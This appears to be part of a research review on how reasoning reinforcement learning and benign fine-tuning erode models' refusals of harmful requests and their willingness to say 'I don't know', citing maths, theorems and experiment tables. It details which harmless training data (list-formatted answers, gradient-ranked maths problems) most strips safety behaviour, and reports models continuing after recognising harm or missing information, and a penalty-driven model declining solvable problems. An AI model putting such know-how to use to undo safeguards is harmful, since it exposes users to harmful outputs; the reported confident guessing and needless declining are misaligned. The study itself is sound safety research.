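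Researchers can measure how close a behavior is to reasoning tasks in at least three ways. They can compare the prompts, for example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They can compare the form of the responses, such as whether both consist of numbered steps. Or they can check whether responses that show the behavior earn reward more or less often than responses that don't. These measures can disagree. A request for a bomb recipe doesn't resemble a geometry problem, but a reply that complied would be a series of steps leading to a result, much like a worked solution.

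### How the reward shifts a model's responses

Cho and colleagues calculated what a model would do if reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached its best possible result. They treat each response as following one of a fixed set of routes, and assume that on a given prompt each route has a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe. The best possible model then uses each route this often:

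new share of a route = old share × exp(success rate ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here β (beta) is the weight of the KL penalty, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference copy.

Suppose a model tries to answer a hard problem half the time and declines the other half. Trying succeeds 30% of the time, and declining never does. With β at 0.1, the weight on trying is multiplied by exp(0.3 ÷ 0.1), about 20.1, and the weight on declining by exp(0) = 1. The probability of declining therefore falls from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 20.1), or about 5%. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates.

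| Success rate when the model tries | Factor for trying | Declining before | Declining after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 50% | 26.9% |
| 30% | 20.1 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 403 | 50% | 0.2% |

If no response ever earns reward, every factor is 1 and nothing changes. This applies to harmful requests, because no reply to them can earn a reward for correct mathematics. Cho and colleagues conclude that training should not change how often the model refuses them.

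Their second theorem extends this to any behavior. Writing w for exp(success rate ÷ β), it says:

change in a behavior's frequency = covariance of the behavior with w ÷ average of w

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so a behavior changes only to the extent that it varies with success. Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal. In the example, the covariance of declining with w is −4.77 and the average of w is 10.54. Dividing the first by the second gives a fall in declining of 45.3 points.

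A behavior's covariance with reward predicts how much training will change it, and the direction depends on whether the behavior helps or hurts the score. Putting the answer inside the required box is as close to the task as declining is, but it covaries positively with success, and training strengthens it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The calculation assumes that a model can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others, but real models use the same weights for every prompt. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether Python functions were correct, and in one run they used only functions with bugs. By step 30, the share of correct functions that the model called correct had fallen from 80% to 0%. A theorem that treats each prompt separately would predict no change, because the training included no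 correct functions.

Their explanation uses the gradient of an answer, which is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. If the gradients for two prompts point the same way, training on one also changes the answer to the other. In the code models, the gradients for buggy and correct functions were so similar that training toward the answer "buggy" on one kind of function raised the likelihood of that answer almost as much on the other. The gradients for refusing a harmful request and solving an equation are presumably much less similar, but they could still overlap.

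The theorem also describes an endpoint that real training seldom reaches. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one, far below the 0.1 in the example. At 0.001, a route that succeeds 1% of the time gets a factor of about 22,000. If training reached that endpoint, declining would nearly disappear on any problem the model can occasionally solve. Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

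The calculation assumes a fixed reference model, but DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference model every 400 steps. If training reached the endpoint in the example and then started again with the new model as its reference, declining would fall from 50% to 4.7% and then to about 0.2%, as if the penalty had been half as strong all along. The last stage of R1's own training alone ran for 1,700 steps, long enough for four replacements if the company kept the same schedule, so the penalty did not keep R1 close to its starting point.

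Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on the change for prompts where safety and success do vary together. The limit depends on how far the new model's choice of routes has moved from the old one's. It can be very loose: in the example, it allows a change of 90 points where the actual change is 45. If the model had initially declined 90% of the time, the limit would be about 197 points, which is uninformative because a rate can't change by more than 100.

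### Losing "I don't know"

Admitting ignorance is the best test of the theorem because it competes directly with answers that earn reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO with a rule-based reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

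The team then tested the models on questions with no answer. Some were word problems with a missing or contradictory condition, and others were factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of 600 word problems. Afterward it declined 8%, a drop of almost three-quarters. Shi and colleagues report that the rate fell substantially for every model on every test set, in some cases by more than 80%. Across the four models and three test sets, the rates after training ranged from 0% to 16%, and all but one were below 10%.

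The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the change, but it can't explain why the loss extended to these questions. None of them appeared in training, and even if they had, no reply to an unanswerable question could have earned the reward, so the theorem would still predict no change. The models must have learned to answer on solvable problems and carried the habit over to unsolvable ones, including factual questions that involve no mathematics. Bottman and Oblomkov found the same kind of carryover between buggy and correct functions.

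The size of the drop depends partly on how the team counted. They counted a model as declining only if it wrote the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that pointed out the missing condition in other words scored as if it had guessed. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, with a language model as a judge that also accepted hedging and requests for clarification. They compared reasoning and instruction-tuned models from six families and found a larger gap between answering well and declining well in the reasoning models, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

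Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning training, but most of their evidence comes from released models that differ in more than one way. One pair, for instance, compares an R1 distillation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but DeepSeek-AI did not train the distillation with reinforcement learning or build it from the Instruct model. The before-and-after results from Shi and colleagues are better evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Tu and colleagues' counts of unanswered factual questions are consistent with both studies, but the training history of the models they tested is less certain.

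The chains of thought show when the models noticed a problem, which the scores don't measure. On questions that lacked necessary information, the reasoning models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their chain of thought, and then kept going. People who took a similar test spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models that Yong and Bach studied likewise recognized that requests were harmful and then continued toward an answer. Both groups of models seem to notice the problem but lack the habit of stopping.

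### Paying for the admission

Shi and colleagues also mixed examples of the desired behavior into reasoning training and rewarded it, as suggested in the previous section for harmful requests. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

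| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Three of the four models learned to decline far more often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had before training. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of its problems were unanswerable, but its refusal rate averaged about 90% when 30% were. Replacing only 1% of the problems had little effect on any of the models. The two Instruct models learned fastest, often within 50 steps.

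The repair lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points on a 2023 mathematics competition and by up to 5 points on grade-school problems. Some of this loss may come from mistakes in the training data. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, only about 87% of its changes had worked. Where a change left a problem solvable, training would have rewarded the model for giving up on it.

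The factual results are also less reassuring than they look, because all five tests of accuracy on answerable questions were mathematics tests. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% in the last column, and the study doesn't rule out that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 99%, was close to doing so. The test needs ordinary factual questions alongside the unanswerable ones, just as tests of refusal need harmless requests.

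Other reward designs have also made models decline to answer more often. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO with a reward that also penalized reasoning after the model had established whether information was missing. Correct abstention rose by an average of 14.7%, and chains of thought became 44% shorter. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that also earned reward for explaining what was missing. The model was competitive with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions.

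A reward can also push too far the other way. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the model is right a share p of the time, answering pays more on average than declining as long as:

penalty < p ÷ (1 − p)

The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at about 2.3. The results imply that it kept answering with a penalty of about 3 but nearly stopped with one of about 9, claiming ignorance on problems it could have solved. It probably kept answering under the lower penalty because training improved its accuracy, which raised the break-even point. These figures come from one run at the lower penalty and two at the higher.

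An ordinary right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, so answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance whenever the model has any chance of being right. This reward nearly eliminates admissions of ignorance, while a reward that penalizes wrong answers can make them the dominant response, even though admitting ignorance is equally close to the task under both.

### Similar prompts

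The research on similar prompts uses supervised fine-tuning, so it is more relevant to distillation than to reasoning reinforcement learning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals weaken more when the safety examples resemble the later training data. They taught pretrained Llama-2 models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. For each later task, they chose the safety examples most similar to its data, the least similar ones, or a random set. They then trained the models on that task and measured how often the models answered harmful requests.

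The table gives the share of harmful answers for the models with 5,000 safety examples. The rows marked "before" are averages over all the tasks in the study.

| Model and later training | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, before | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, summaries of chats | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
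| 13B, before | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B, general instructions | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, summaries of chats | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The models with the most similar safety data ended up least safe in most comparisons, by as much as 10.3 points on these harmless tasks. But the larger model with similar data was already 6.3 points less safe before the later training, so more than half of its largest gap may not come from that training. The gaps are also small compared with the effect of the later training itself, which raised harmful answers by 29 to 65 points, depending on the model, the task and the safety examples. When the later data was openly harmful, one comparison went the other way.

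Even this modest effect may not come from the prompts. Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity from the model's activations after it had read the prompt and its answer, so their score reflects both. None of their later tasks was mathematics or code.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, give a stronger reason to doubt that this kind of similarity predicts lost refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples and then gave it 520 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, it fully complied with none of them. After training on 100 random grade-school math problems from GSM8K, it complied with 41%. They also ranked the GSM8K problems by how closely they resembled harmful examples inside the model, using the same kind of score as Hsiung and colleagues. The model complied with 18.3% of the instructions after training on the 100 most similar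 problems and 47.3% after training on the 100 least similar, the reverse of what the score should predict.

### Similar forms of response

The form of the answers made a large difference in the same study. He and colleagues took 100 random examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and rewrote only the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning.

| 100 training examples | Harmful instructions followed |
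| --- | --- |
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| The same examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca mathematics and unit conversions | 56.3% |
| Random GSM8K problems | 41.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

Changing the form of the answers did almost as much damage as training on openly harmful examples. The rates are averages over five runs, and some varied widely (the standard deviation for GSM8K was 17.5 points), but the gap between the first two rows is far too large to be noise. He et al. suggest that lists and calculations teach the model to open its response with something like "1. The first step is" instead of an apology. This fits Qi et al.'s finding that refusal training mostly affects the opening words.

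The damage to refusals had little to do with learning mathematics, since training on the 100 random GSM8K problems raised the model's accuracy on that benchmark only from 18.4% to 21.0%. Refusals can erode long before a model becomes noticeably better at reasoning.

This experiment's results probably apply less to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and its usual form of response already succeeds. The form of a response may still matter there, as it may have for R1's censored political replies, which look nothing like long worked solutions.

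### Refusals as a counterexample

Training on mathematics erodes refusals of harmful requests, which is hard to explain by similarity between prompts, since math problems look very little like harmful requests. An explanation based on reward fits better. In two studies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mostly lost a behavior that competed with reward and mostly kept one that had no link to it. Shi and colleagues found that the share of unanswerable word problems the model declined fell from 30% to 8%. When Cho and colleagues trained the model on mathematics, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 14.5% to 16.8%.

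That comparison isn't controlled. The two teams used different problems and algorithms, and Shi and colleagues may have trained the model harder. Cho and colleagues didn't count how often their model admitted ignorance, so it might have kept that habit too. A single run that measured both behaviors at every checkpoint would be much better evidence.

The theorem predicts no rise in harmful answers, so the small rise still needs an explanation. A model may have a single general habit of declining, so that punishing "I don't know" on mathematics problems also weakens "I can't help with that." The loss of "I don't know" did spread from mathematics to factual questions. But if there were only one habit, refusals should have fallen much further, assuming the training by Cho and colleagues did reduce admissions of ignorance. The two kinds of declining are probably separate enough that only a little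 of the loss carries over.

He and colleagues measured that carryover by comparing the gradients of harmless training examples with those of harmful answers, using only the first ten tokens of each response. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, lists scored 0.05 and GSM8K math problems 0.01, while random examples averaged −0.04. So training on math problems pushed the weights very slightly toward answering harmful requests, and training on random examples pushed them slightly away.

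A ranking based on gradients also worked where the similarity score had failed. It favored examples whose gradients pointed toward harmful answers and away from safe ones. The 100 highest-ranked GSM8K problems led to a compliance rate of 53.4%, and the 100 lowest-ranked to 19.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the highest-ranked problems and to 19.2% with the lowest-ranked. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, or the lowest-ranked problems may have taught the model less mathematics.

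The ranking worked only when it included the safe answers. When the team compared Alpaca examples only with harmful answers, the lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked ones (53.1% against 46.6%). Adding the safe answers changed these figures to 3.8% for the lowest-ranked and 66.5% for the highest-ranked. A harmless example's similarity to harmful ones is therefore a poor predictor by itself, even when measured with gradients. It also matters whether the example pulls the model away from the refusals it already gives.
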